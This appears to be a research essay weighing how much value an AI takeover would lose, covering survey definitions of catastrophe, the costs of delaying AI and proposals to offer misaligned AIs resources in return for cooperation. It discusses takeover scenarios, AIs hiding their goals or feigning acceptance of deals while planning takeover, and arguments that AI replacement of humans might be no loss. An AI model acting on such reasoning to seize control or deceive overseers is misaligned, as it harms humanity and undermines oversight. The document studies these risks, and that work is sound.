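Losing 20 billion galaxies to AIs is a great loss only if humans would have used them better. On a linear view, a takeover that leaves humans with nothing loses R × (v_H − v_A), where v_H and v_A are the value that humans and AIs create with each unit of resources. Most of the calculations so far have set v_A to zero, which assumes that AIs would create nothing of value with their galaxies. If AIs created half as much value per galaxy as humans, the loss would halve. If they created more than humans, the takeover would be a gain on this measure, even if it killed billions of people.

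It is hard to estimate v_H as well, and it may be much lower than most people would expect.

### How much of the possible value would humans achieve?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with a best feasible future, one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much. They think a surviving civilisation could easily fall short of that even if its people were rich, free and content.

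On a linear view, even an ideal society falls far short of the best possible outcome if it stays in one galaxy. But a civilisation that settled every galaxy could also achieve very little if it made a serious moral mistake. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, brutal punishment or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't think these were wrong. Today, farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year.

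Future people could make similar mistakes about minds that run on computers. They might own these minds the way we own software, and give them much worse lives than the minds could have had. Or they might give the minds full voting rights and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Galaxies full of blissful machines would be nearly ideal if only experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs knowledge and friendship.

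Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one mistake could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile has 0.48. A civilisation that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth also gets only about 0.03. This result depends on multiplying the factors, since averaging them would give the same civilisation 0.73. Some factors seem to multiply, since a huge population adds nothing if its lives have no value, but it is less obvious that a happy and free society with little diversity would lose nearly all its value.

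Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. They point out that wealth, city sizes and book popularity are similarly unequal. In one survey they mention, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet. But if the best uses are that much better, on a linear view a mostly great future requires most galaxies to contain almost exactly the right thing.

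A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren, and that our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

### Agreement and trade

People might reach a narrow target if they aimed at it, a possibility that Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines. The essay gives MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5–10% of its possible value if humanity survives. In an earlier book, he put the figure below 1%.

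Superintelligent advisers could help everyone think better about ethics, but Forethought doubts that this would lead people both to agree on the correct view and to act on it. People could choose AI advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers today. Any objective moral truths may seem so strange that few people would want to follow them, and if there are none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

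People might also become more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. But billionaires, who have about $16 trillion between them, each year give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn. Some selfish desires, such as wanting ever more shrines to oneself, have no natural limit.

Forethought thinks trade is more promising. For example, most people might want a comfortable utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

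Trade achieves much less when several groups have linear values and want different things. If a hundred such groups divide the galaxies equally, and none of them cares about what the others produce, each gets 1% of what it would have got from controlling them all. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two groups that both care about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group of environmentalists.

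Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Concentrated power is another danger, since a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

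These arguments also affect the value of what survivors keep after a takeover. Suppose humans have one galaxy, and AIs have the other 20 billion and don't much care which of several methods they use to pursue their goals. If humans could trade with the AIs to get them to choose methods that added a billionth of v_H per galaxy, the improvement would be worth as much as 20 galaxies in human hands. The survivors' influence would then matter more than their own galaxy. But the AIs could equally threaten to do things that humans hate.

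Humans might also lower v_H by how they stay in control. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely hard both to avoid creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity and to avoid mistreating AIs. If humans stayed in charge by confining trillions of minds against their will, v_H might even be negative. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral* points out that getting AIs to do what people want would not prevent this, because people may want the wrong things. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise doubt that AIs should follow human preferences, since some humans are sadists.

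### Would human civilisation last long enough?

Humans who avoid an AI takeover might still destroy themselves later. Thorstad has argued that the expected value of the future is much smaller than longtermists suppose if this risk continues and expansion into space is limited. In a simple version of the argument, civilisation has the same chance r of ending in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

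v × (1 − r) / r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Removing all of this century's risk would raise it to five. The gain is exactly one century's worth whatever the risk per century, because all the later risks remain.

Expansion into space makes later centuries more valuable, but only up to a point. A civilisation cannot spread faster than light, so the volume it occupies can grow no faster than the cube of time, while its chance of having survived falls exponentially if the risk per century is constant. With a risk of only 0.1% per century, it would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years, and even that would be too short to reach the nearest large galaxy. Humans would then almost certainly never use most of the 20 billion galaxies.

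The usual reply is that risk won't stay constant. If we are living through an unusually dangerous period, with a 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and almost none afterwards, humanity has a 64% chance of a very long future. Widely separated settlements would help, because a war or plague in one wouldn't destroy the others. But they would offer less protection from misaligned AIs, which could send probes after people. Lasting safety from AI would have to come from something else, such as well-behaved AIs that reliably stop dangerous ones.

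Another reply is that the risk might not stay high. Even if there is only a 1% chance that it falls almost to zero in time, humans would use about 1% of the reachable region in expectation, or 200 million galaxies. On a linear view, the stakes are still enormous. The argument from continuing risk therefore greatly reduces the expected loss from a takeover only for someone who is very confident that the risk will stay high.

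AIs would face risks too, but perhaps different ones. If AIs had a 90% chance of lasting long enough to use the galaxies and humans had a 10% chance, AIs would need to create only one ninth as much value per galaxy as humans for the takeover to cause no loss on average.

### Could AIs be good successors?

Christiano asks which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see spread through the universe. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must achieve at least 90% of what humanity would achieve with an aligned AI. A takeover by such an AI would therefore lose at most a tenth as much as an extinction that left the galaxies empty.

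Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align them, which corresponds to v_A = 0.25 × v_H. He said that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

Christiano stresses that an AI can have morally important feelings without wanting anything good. We should treat such an AI kindly, but that is no reason to give it the universe. He thinks comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as comparing them to our children, as people who expect AIs to be worthy heirs often do. It isn't obvious that a universe run by an automated PepsiCo would be worth much. He also warns that developers could train AIs to seem sympathetic, which would make it hard to judge which ones deserve our trust.

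However, he thinks at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose engineers simulated evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then gave that civilisation control. Nobody would have designed its members to share our values, but they would have developed much as we did, so it is hard to see why they would make much worse use of the stars. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect swap homes, and all of them could avoid a 10% risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilisations from exploiting this arrangement, each could first test whether the simulated civilisation would hand over control in the same way.

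Christiano knows that the plan is wildly impractical. It shows at most that an AI need not share our exact goals to be a good successor, and it is little evidence about AIs that companies train to do useful work. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because humans could then take their time and choose a successor later if they wanted one.

Forethought's work on moral agreement gives another reason to think that v_A might be close to v_H. After long reflection under good conditions, there might be almost no agreement among humans or AIs about what is best. Humans might agree with one another but not with AIs. Or large numbers of humans, aliens and AIs might come to agree, perhaps because the arguments for the correct view are much stronger than those for the alternatives.

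A takeover would be worst if humans would agree with one another but not with AIs. Forethought finds this less likely than either general agreement or general disagreement, because what humans have in common seems too vague to lead them all to the same narrow target. If nobody agrees, most people would consider nearly all of the universe wasted even under human control. If almost everyone agrees, AIs might use much of it well.

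But even with general agreement about what is good, some takeovers could still be harmful. An AI might know what is good and not care. Humans would also have many different values and could trade with one another, whereas a takeover might direct all resources toward a single goal.

### Might AIs do better than humans, or much worse?

Some people think AIs would do at least as well as humans. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post by Matthew Barnett, suggests that the opposite view often comes from a stereotype, the "paperclip maximizer", which turns everything into paperclips. Misaligned AIs could have complex interests and rich lives. If they treated their own kind well and had no desire to farm animals, they might create more welfare per galaxy than humans would.

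A critic replying to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* admits that no single consideration makes a strong case that unaligned AIs would be less valuable than humans, but expects only a minority of the beings who ever live to be created for economic production. If so, the value of the future depends most on whether those in charge deliberately create good lives.

Forethought makes a related point by analogy with book collectors, who end up with far more books than people who buy them only to learn things. AIs with almost any goal would need knowledge and great feats of engineering, so if these are good in themselves, v_A is above zero. But AIs that produced them only as a means would produce less than a civilisation that valued them for their own sake. If the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary ones, the difference could be very large.

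On many views, the AIs' use of the universe would also be worth little if nobody in it could feel anything. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, quotes Bostrom's phrase for this, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett considers the worry confused, because it assumes without justification that biological brains have a special quality that computers can't reproduce. Dylan Richardson, a commenter on the post, replies that AIs could be conscious in ways very unlike ours. They might have only brief mental states that end with each task, or feel bursts of agony that stop when they receive approval.

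AIs could make v_A negative without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and an AI might build billions of workers that feel pain if this were the most efficient way to keep them from damaging themselves. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder design.

### How the loss changes with v_A

Suppose that either humans or AIs would use all 20 billion galaxies, and that the best possible use of a galaxy has a value of 100%. The table shows how much value a takeover would lose, in billions of perfectly used galaxies, if humans would have achieved 100%, 10% or 5% of the possible value per galaxy. The 10% and 5% figures match the ends of MacAskill's range.

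| AIs' value per galaxy | Loss if humans achieve 100% | Loss if humans achieve 10% | Loss if humans achieve 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 22 | 4 | 3 |
| 0% | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 19.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | 0 | gain of 1 |
| 20% | 16 | gain of 2 | gain of 3 |

If humans would use the universe perfectly, the size of the loss depends little on whether the AIs would achieve none of the possible value or 10% of it. If humans would achieve only 5–10%, the same difference can turn a huge loss into no loss, or into a gain. Someone who expects little of humanity therefore has more reason to want a good estimate of v_A.

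We have to average over many possible AIs. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the AIs do as well as humans, a 65% chance that they achieve nothing, and a 10% chance that they do as much harm as humans would do good. The average v_A is then 0.15 × v_H, and a takeover loses 85% as much as leaving the galaxies empty. If the harmful AIs did three times as much harm, the average would be slightly below zero, and a takeover would be worse than an asteroid that killed everyone and left no successors.

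If v_A equals v_H, the number of galaxies humans keep doesn't affect the total. If v_A is higher, the formula implies that each galaxy left to humans makes the outcome slightly worse.

### Does preventing a takeover only delay it?

Barnett argues in his 2026 post that the case for slowing AI down treats a takeover too much like an asteroid strike, even though AIs that destroyed humanity would probably go on to spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He thinks it would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but that we should weigh their deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save.

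He would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point. Cutting the risk by one point saves 80 million people on average, while he thinks AI might have saved nearly a billion of the people who would die during a ten-year delay.

Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, points out that some AI-related disasters would leave no successors. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AIs could keep themselves running without humans, the power stations would fail and the AIs would shut down.

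The commenter Denkenberger objects that present lives dominate the comparison only if AIs would use the universe almost exactly as well as humans. If the reachable universe could support 10³⁵ lives, a difference between v_H and v_A of one part in 10²⁵ would equal the value of 10 billion lives. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two were that close.

Barnett replies that Denkenberger assumes humans who avoid a takeover now will stay in control for billions of years. If they would lose control later anyway, preventing a takeover only gives them a little more time on Earth. Only the value of that delay is then at stake, and it is tiny by astronomical standards.

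We can test this by letting p be the chance that humans who avoid a takeover now keep control permanently. Setting aside any benefit from the delay itself, preventing the takeover is worth

p × R × (v_H − v_A).

Barnett is right if p, the chance of permanent human control, is zero. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but notes that even a 99.9999999% chance of this leaves astronomical stakes. In that case p is one in a billion, and preventing takeover is still worth 20 galaxies if the AIs would do nothing of value. If ten billion people at a time lived on Earth during a thousand-year delay, for a hundred years each, the delay would allow 10¹¹ lives. If the reachable universe could support 10³⁵ lives, the delay would matter more than the chance of permanent control only if p were below 10⁻²⁴.

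Vasco Grilo, also commenting on the post, suggests that the difference between the two futures might fade to almost nothing. This is a stronger objection than that humans will probably lose control, because it implies that preventing a takeover has almost no lasting effect in any case. Barnett similarly thinks anyone who favours delay must show that it has a permanent and predictable effect, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. We can't reliably predict the effects of housing policy over thirty years, let alone AI policy over billions of years.

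But some effects may be easier to predict than others. Charlie Guthmann compares the question to predicting, 5 million years ago, what the arrival of humans would mean for chimpanzees. Nobody could have predicted the details, but someone might have guessed that humans would come to dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. He also criticises Barnett for treating the long-term harms of AI as unknowable while taking the medical benefits for granted.

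A head start in space should also have a lasting effect. If humans sent out probes before losing control of the Earth, they could keep the galaxies those probes reached first, although the AIs on board could still go wrong.

A delay could be valuable even if humans were certain to lose control, because it could change who replaces them. Suppose humans use an extra fifty years to learn how to build better successors, and this raises v_A from zero to 1% of v_H. On a linear view, that is as valuable as human control of 200 million galaxies. If people knowingly chose those successors, the human share might not fall.

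### Evidence about v_A

The evidence about v_A is very weak and consists mostly of arguments and analogies. *Balancing safety and waste*, a draft post, proposes a rough model that compares how morally good a superintelligence's goals and future humans' goals would be. Such a model can make the assumptions explicit, but its inputs would still be guesses.

Barnett thinks current AI models behave ethically and thoughtfully in the vast majority of conversations. If misaligned AIs were much like them, v_A might be fairly high. But only misaligned AIs matter here, and they are the least like the models Barnett describes. Good behaviour in conversation is also weak evidence of what an AI would do with a galaxy.

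Research on consciousness could show whether AIs have experiences, and whether those experiences are pleasant. An AI's own reports are poor evidence, because AIs learn to talk about feelings from human writing and developers can train them to claim or deny having them. We also have no accepted theory of consciousness that could settle the question without such reports. Even with a perfect theory that we could apply to the AIs themselves, we would still not know what kinds of minds they would choose to create.

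Researchers could also ask many different AIs to reflect on ethics at length and see whether they reach similar conclusions. This would give some evidence on Forethought's question about general agreement. But today's AIs learn from much the same human writing, so they might agree because of this shared training rather than because the arguments are good. Agreement among AIs with very different origins would be better evidence, though researchers would also have to show that the AIs would act on their conclusions once nobody could stop them.

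## Which forecasts and decisions depend on the scope chosen?

How someone answers a survey about AI risk, and which policies they support, can depend on whether they count losses only on Earth or across every reachable galaxy.

### What the forecasts count

Some of the most widely quoted forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's 2023 survey, which asked some participants how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, or one limited to the next hundred years. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%. The paper presents these results under a heading that mentions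 only extinction.

The word "similarly" makes the answer depend on scope. Suppose two researchers both expect a 5% chance that AIs kill everyone and a 15% chance that AIs take over and let people live comfortably on an Earth they can never leave. One includes the loss of other galaxies, thinks the two outcomes are about equally severe, and answers 20%, while the other counts only losses on Earth and answers 5%. Readers of the results would think the two disagreed about AI, even though their forecasts are the same.

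*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the first version had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, with the median up to 10% and the mean up to 18.3%. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports these figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and warns against reading them as the chance of extinction alone. The two medians are roughly comparable because the wording is the same, but they don't show whether researchers had become more worried about extinction or about disempowerment.

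The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe by its death toll. The institute asked a panel of experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%. This definition excludes a takeover that kills nobody, even if humans lose many galaxies as a result.

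An earlier project by the institute defined existential catastrophe to cover extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant a world population below a million, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. People who kept the Earth and today's economy would be far above both limits.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios by severity. "Deviation" covers minor incidents, and "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people could still contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the main example. A takeover that leaves people comfortable is hard to place because it is permanent but does little damage on the Playbook's scale. That scale measures economic cost and reaches its maximum at $550 trillion, or about $67,000 for each person alive. It doesn't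 count lost galaxies, but the Playbook draws the line for strict loss of control at the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could include them. The Playbook doesn't analyse human disempowerment, because disempowerment is so uncertain, and it gives no probabilities for the three categories.

The table applies these definitions, and a forecast that AI will kill all humans, to three possible outcomes.

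| What the forecast or category covers | Nobody dies, but AIs confine humans to the Earth for ever | AI kills a billion people within five years, then humans regain control | AIs quickly kill all but 10,000 people, whom they keep in a reserve for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: extinction or similar disempowerment | Depends on the respondent | No | Very probably |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: over 10% die | No | Yes | Yes |
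| The institute's earlier project: extinction or collapse | No | No | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues: strict loss of control | Unclear | No | Probably |
| AI kills all humans | No | No | No |

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same week, Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes this as support for the extinction warning, but people could lose control permanently and still survive.

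We can't tell from these numbers which group is more worried. The institute's 10% includes disasters from which humans recover and excludes takeovers that kill few people, so someone could give it a higher or lower number than the AI Impacts question without contradicting themselves. It also assumes rapid progress and counts only events by 2100, while the first AI Impacts question has neither restriction. Answers also depend on who is asked. People who came to a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered with 16.2%.

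Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in also forecasting smaller losses, since we can observe them and may learn from them about the larger risks. In one such project, AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But a record of deaths and financial losses would be a poor guide to the risk of a peaceful takeover, which might cause neither.

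### When the death toll should change what people do

Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that, on typical worldviews, your actions shouldn't depend much on whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people on average. We can test this by comparing work that prevents takeovers with work that makes them less deadly.

Let f be the fraction of people a takeover kills on average. Let g be how bad everything else about a takeover is, measured so that the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive today count as 1. If the chance of takeover is T, the expected loss is T × (f + g). Cutting T by a fraction x does as much good as cutting f by a fraction y when

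y / x = 1 + g / f.

If only present deaths matter, halving the death toll of a takeover does as much good as halving the chance of takeover. If losing control is as bad as everyone alive today dying, a cut in deaths has to be proportionally larger than a cut in the chance of takeover to do as much good. It has to be five times as large if a takeover would kill 25% of people, and about twice as large if it would kill 90%. On a linear view with 10³⁵ possible future lives, losing control is about 10²⁵ times as bad as everyone alive today dying. Saving everyone who would have died in a takeover would do less good than reducing the chance of takeover by one part in 10²⁵.

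The chance of extinction matters more than the average death toll for people who care about future generations on Earth. A takeover that is certain to kill a quarter of humanity has the same average toll as one with a 25% chance of killing everyone and a 75% chance of killing nobody, but only the second can end human history. Greenblatt makes the same claim, comparing a 10% chance of extinction after a takeover with a 90% chance. The table shows how much of the attainable value a takeover loses in each case, assuming any survivors keep a flourishing Earth and the AIs do nothing of value.

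| Value of a flourishing Earth, as a share of the best feasible future | Loss if extinction is 10% likely | Loss if extinction is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% (linear) | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% (logarithmic) | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% (bounded) | 55% | 95% |
| 80% (bounded) | 28% | 92% |

Greenblatt's claim holds in the first two rows. In the last row, lowering the chance of extinction from 90% to 10% does as much good as cutting the chance of takeover by 70%.

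The estimate of how many people a takeover would kill can also matter to people who cannot make a takeover less deadly. Suppose a donor counts only present lives and can pay for work that lowers the chance of takeover by one in a million. This saves 2,050 lives on average if a takeover kills 25% of people, and 7,380 if it kills 90%. If the same money spent on medicine would save 5,000 lives, medicine saves more lives in the first case and the work on takeover saves more in the second.

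Greenblatt thinks precautions that don't stop AIs from taking over in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, which are more dangerous if there are many rogue AIs and one of them would gain from starting a pandemic. Stockpiling masks and producing vaccines faster would help, and would also be useful against natural pandemics.

Scope could also affect whether people should resist a takeover already under way. Suppose the AIs will kill 25% of people if nobody resists, and 90% if people resist and lose. Someone who counts only present deaths should favour resistance only if the chance of winning is above 72%, even if nobody would die in a successful resistance. On a linear view, a one-in-a-billion chance is more than enough to justify resisting. Many people would find it monstrous to sacrifice billions of lives for such a small chance. This is another case of the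 problem with gambles on astronomical stakes.

### Ten years of delay

At Ord's rate of loss, one part in five billion a year, waiting ten years to develop superintelligence would cost about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the reachable region, or 40 of its 20 billion galaxies. Suppose the delay lowers the chance of takeover from T to T − Δ, and AIs would do nothing of value with the galaxies. On a linear view, humans can expect a fraction 1 − T of the region's value if they go ahead now, and (1 − T + Δ) × (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹) if they wait. Waiting is better when, to a very close approximation,

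Δ > 2 × 10⁻⁹ × (1 − T).

If the risk of AI takeover (T) is 20%, the delay has to lower that risk by only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to break even. Lowering it by one percentage point would save 200 million galaxies on average, five million times as many as the delay would lose. If AIs used galaxies half as well as humans, the break-even reduction would be a little over twice as large.

On a linear view, the side effects of a delay matter far more than the lost galaxies. Careful developers might stop while careless ones continued, which could make a takeover more likely. A war or pandemic might destroy civilisation during the delay. A pause might also become permanent and keep humans on Earth for ever. If the chance of that were one in a thousand, the pause would have to lower the risk of takeover by nearly a tenth of a percentage point to compensate.

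Nesov answers the last of these worries in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He thinks humans cause almost all the existential risks they face over the next thousand years, and that a world able to enforce a pause on AI could probably prevent other man-made disasters as well. He suggests that humanity might wait a thousand years before building superintelligence, which would lose only 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the region by Ord's figure. But a world that can enforce a pause on AI may not be able to prevent every other disaster. Training the most capable AIs currently takes huge data centres, which are easy to find, whereas a small laboratory might be enough to start a pandemic.

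Delay looks much worse to someone who cares only about people alive now. Bostrom considers the question from this standpoint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and superintelligence might have saved them. Suppose that the chance of takeover is 20% if development goes ahead now, and that superintelligence, aligned or not, would immediately end death from disease and ageing for everyone it didn't kill. The next table shows how far the risk would have to fall for the delay to save lives overall, counting only people alive today.

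| Share of people a takeover kills | Expected deaths without delay | Delay saves lives if it lowers the risk from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 410 million | Impossible, even at zero risk |
| 50% | 820 million | 5.8% |
| 90% | 1.48 billion | 12.8% |
| 100% | 1.64 billion | 13.7% |

For someone with these values, the difference between 25% and 90% decides whether a ten-year delay could be worthwhile at all. The calculation favours speed by assuming that superintelligence would prevent every ordinary death. It also counts all deaths equally, although most of the people who die in those ten years will be old. Their age matters less if superintelligence would have given them very long lives.

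Nesov criticised this kind of argument before Bostrom's paper appeared. He objects that it puts the health of people now alive ahead of the whole future of humanity, at considerable risk to their own lives. He also notes that people who want to benefit from future medicine could choose cryonics, which means having their bodies frozen after death. Because so few do, he doubts that many people take the argument seriously.

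I think this is weak evidence, because people may reject cryonics for other reasons. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* doubts that a revived brain would continue the same first-person experience, and that cryonic storage would survive a period of upheaval. Someone with these doubts could still hope to be cured by AI while alive.

A government would also have to justify a delay to its citizens. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities don't come from any validated method, and that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On a linear view, a tiny reduction in risk is enough to justify a delay, so the estimate hardly needs to be reliable, but that view is itself controversial. A government that counted only people alive today would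 avoid that objection, but it would need to know whether a delay lowers the risk by six percentage points or by fourteen, and nobody can estimate that reliably.

### Offering AIs a share of the future

In 2025 and 2026, Finnveden and others proposed offering misaligned AIs a share of future resources in return for cooperation. For example, an AI might reveal its real goals or do honest work on safety instead of waiting for a chance to take over.

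The larger the total, the more humans could offer an AI by giving up a small fraction of it. A millionth of the Earth's surface is 510 square kilometres, roughly the area of a city. A millionth of the reachable galaxies is 20,000 galaxies, and if value is linear in resources, humans would give up only a millionth of the value of the future by offering them.

Whether an AI would accept an offer of galaxies instead of attempting a takeover depends on how it values them. Suppose an AI values x galaxies at x / (x + 1), so that one galaxy gives it half the maximum possible value. An offer of 20,000 galaxies would give it 99.995% of that maximum. If it expected to get nothing after a failed takeover, it should accept unless it was more than 99.995% sure of winning.

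An AI that valued galaxies linearly would ask for much more. If it had a 10% chance of taking over, it would want at least 10% of the galaxies. Humans with linear values would expect to lose 10% if the AI tried, so they wouldn't give up more than that. Neither side would gain from the deal unless a takeover attempt would do other damage or the AI could offer useful work. But if one galaxy gave humans half of the most value they could get, they could give the AI 99% of the galaxies and lose almost no value.

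Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs may be more willing to make deals. But other galaxies would have little value to them, because even the nearest large one is 2.5 million light years away. They might prefer more computing power this year, so the resources that matter in such a deal could all be on Earth.

The AI also has to believe that humans will keep their side of the deal. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance of that, no offer, even of every reachable galaxy, is worth more than 20% as much to it as the best possible outcome, and it would do better to attempt a takeover with a 30% chance of success.

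An AI would have good reasons to doubt an offer of galaxies. Humans don't own the galaxies, and no court could force them to keep the promise. They might not have to deliver until long after the AI had lost any power to punish them for breaking it, and the people in charge by then might never have agreed to the deal. Developers also test AIs with invented situations, so a real offer could look like another test.

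Developers could build trust by keeping smaller promises now, such as giving an AI computing time for a project it chooses, and by reserving a communication channel in which they never lie to it. They could also store copies of the AI and records of the deal so that later generations know whom to pay. But humans would also have to trust the AI, which might accept the offer and keep planning a takeover. Developers could withhold most of the payment until they can better check what the AI did. This protects humans but requires the AI to trust them for longer.
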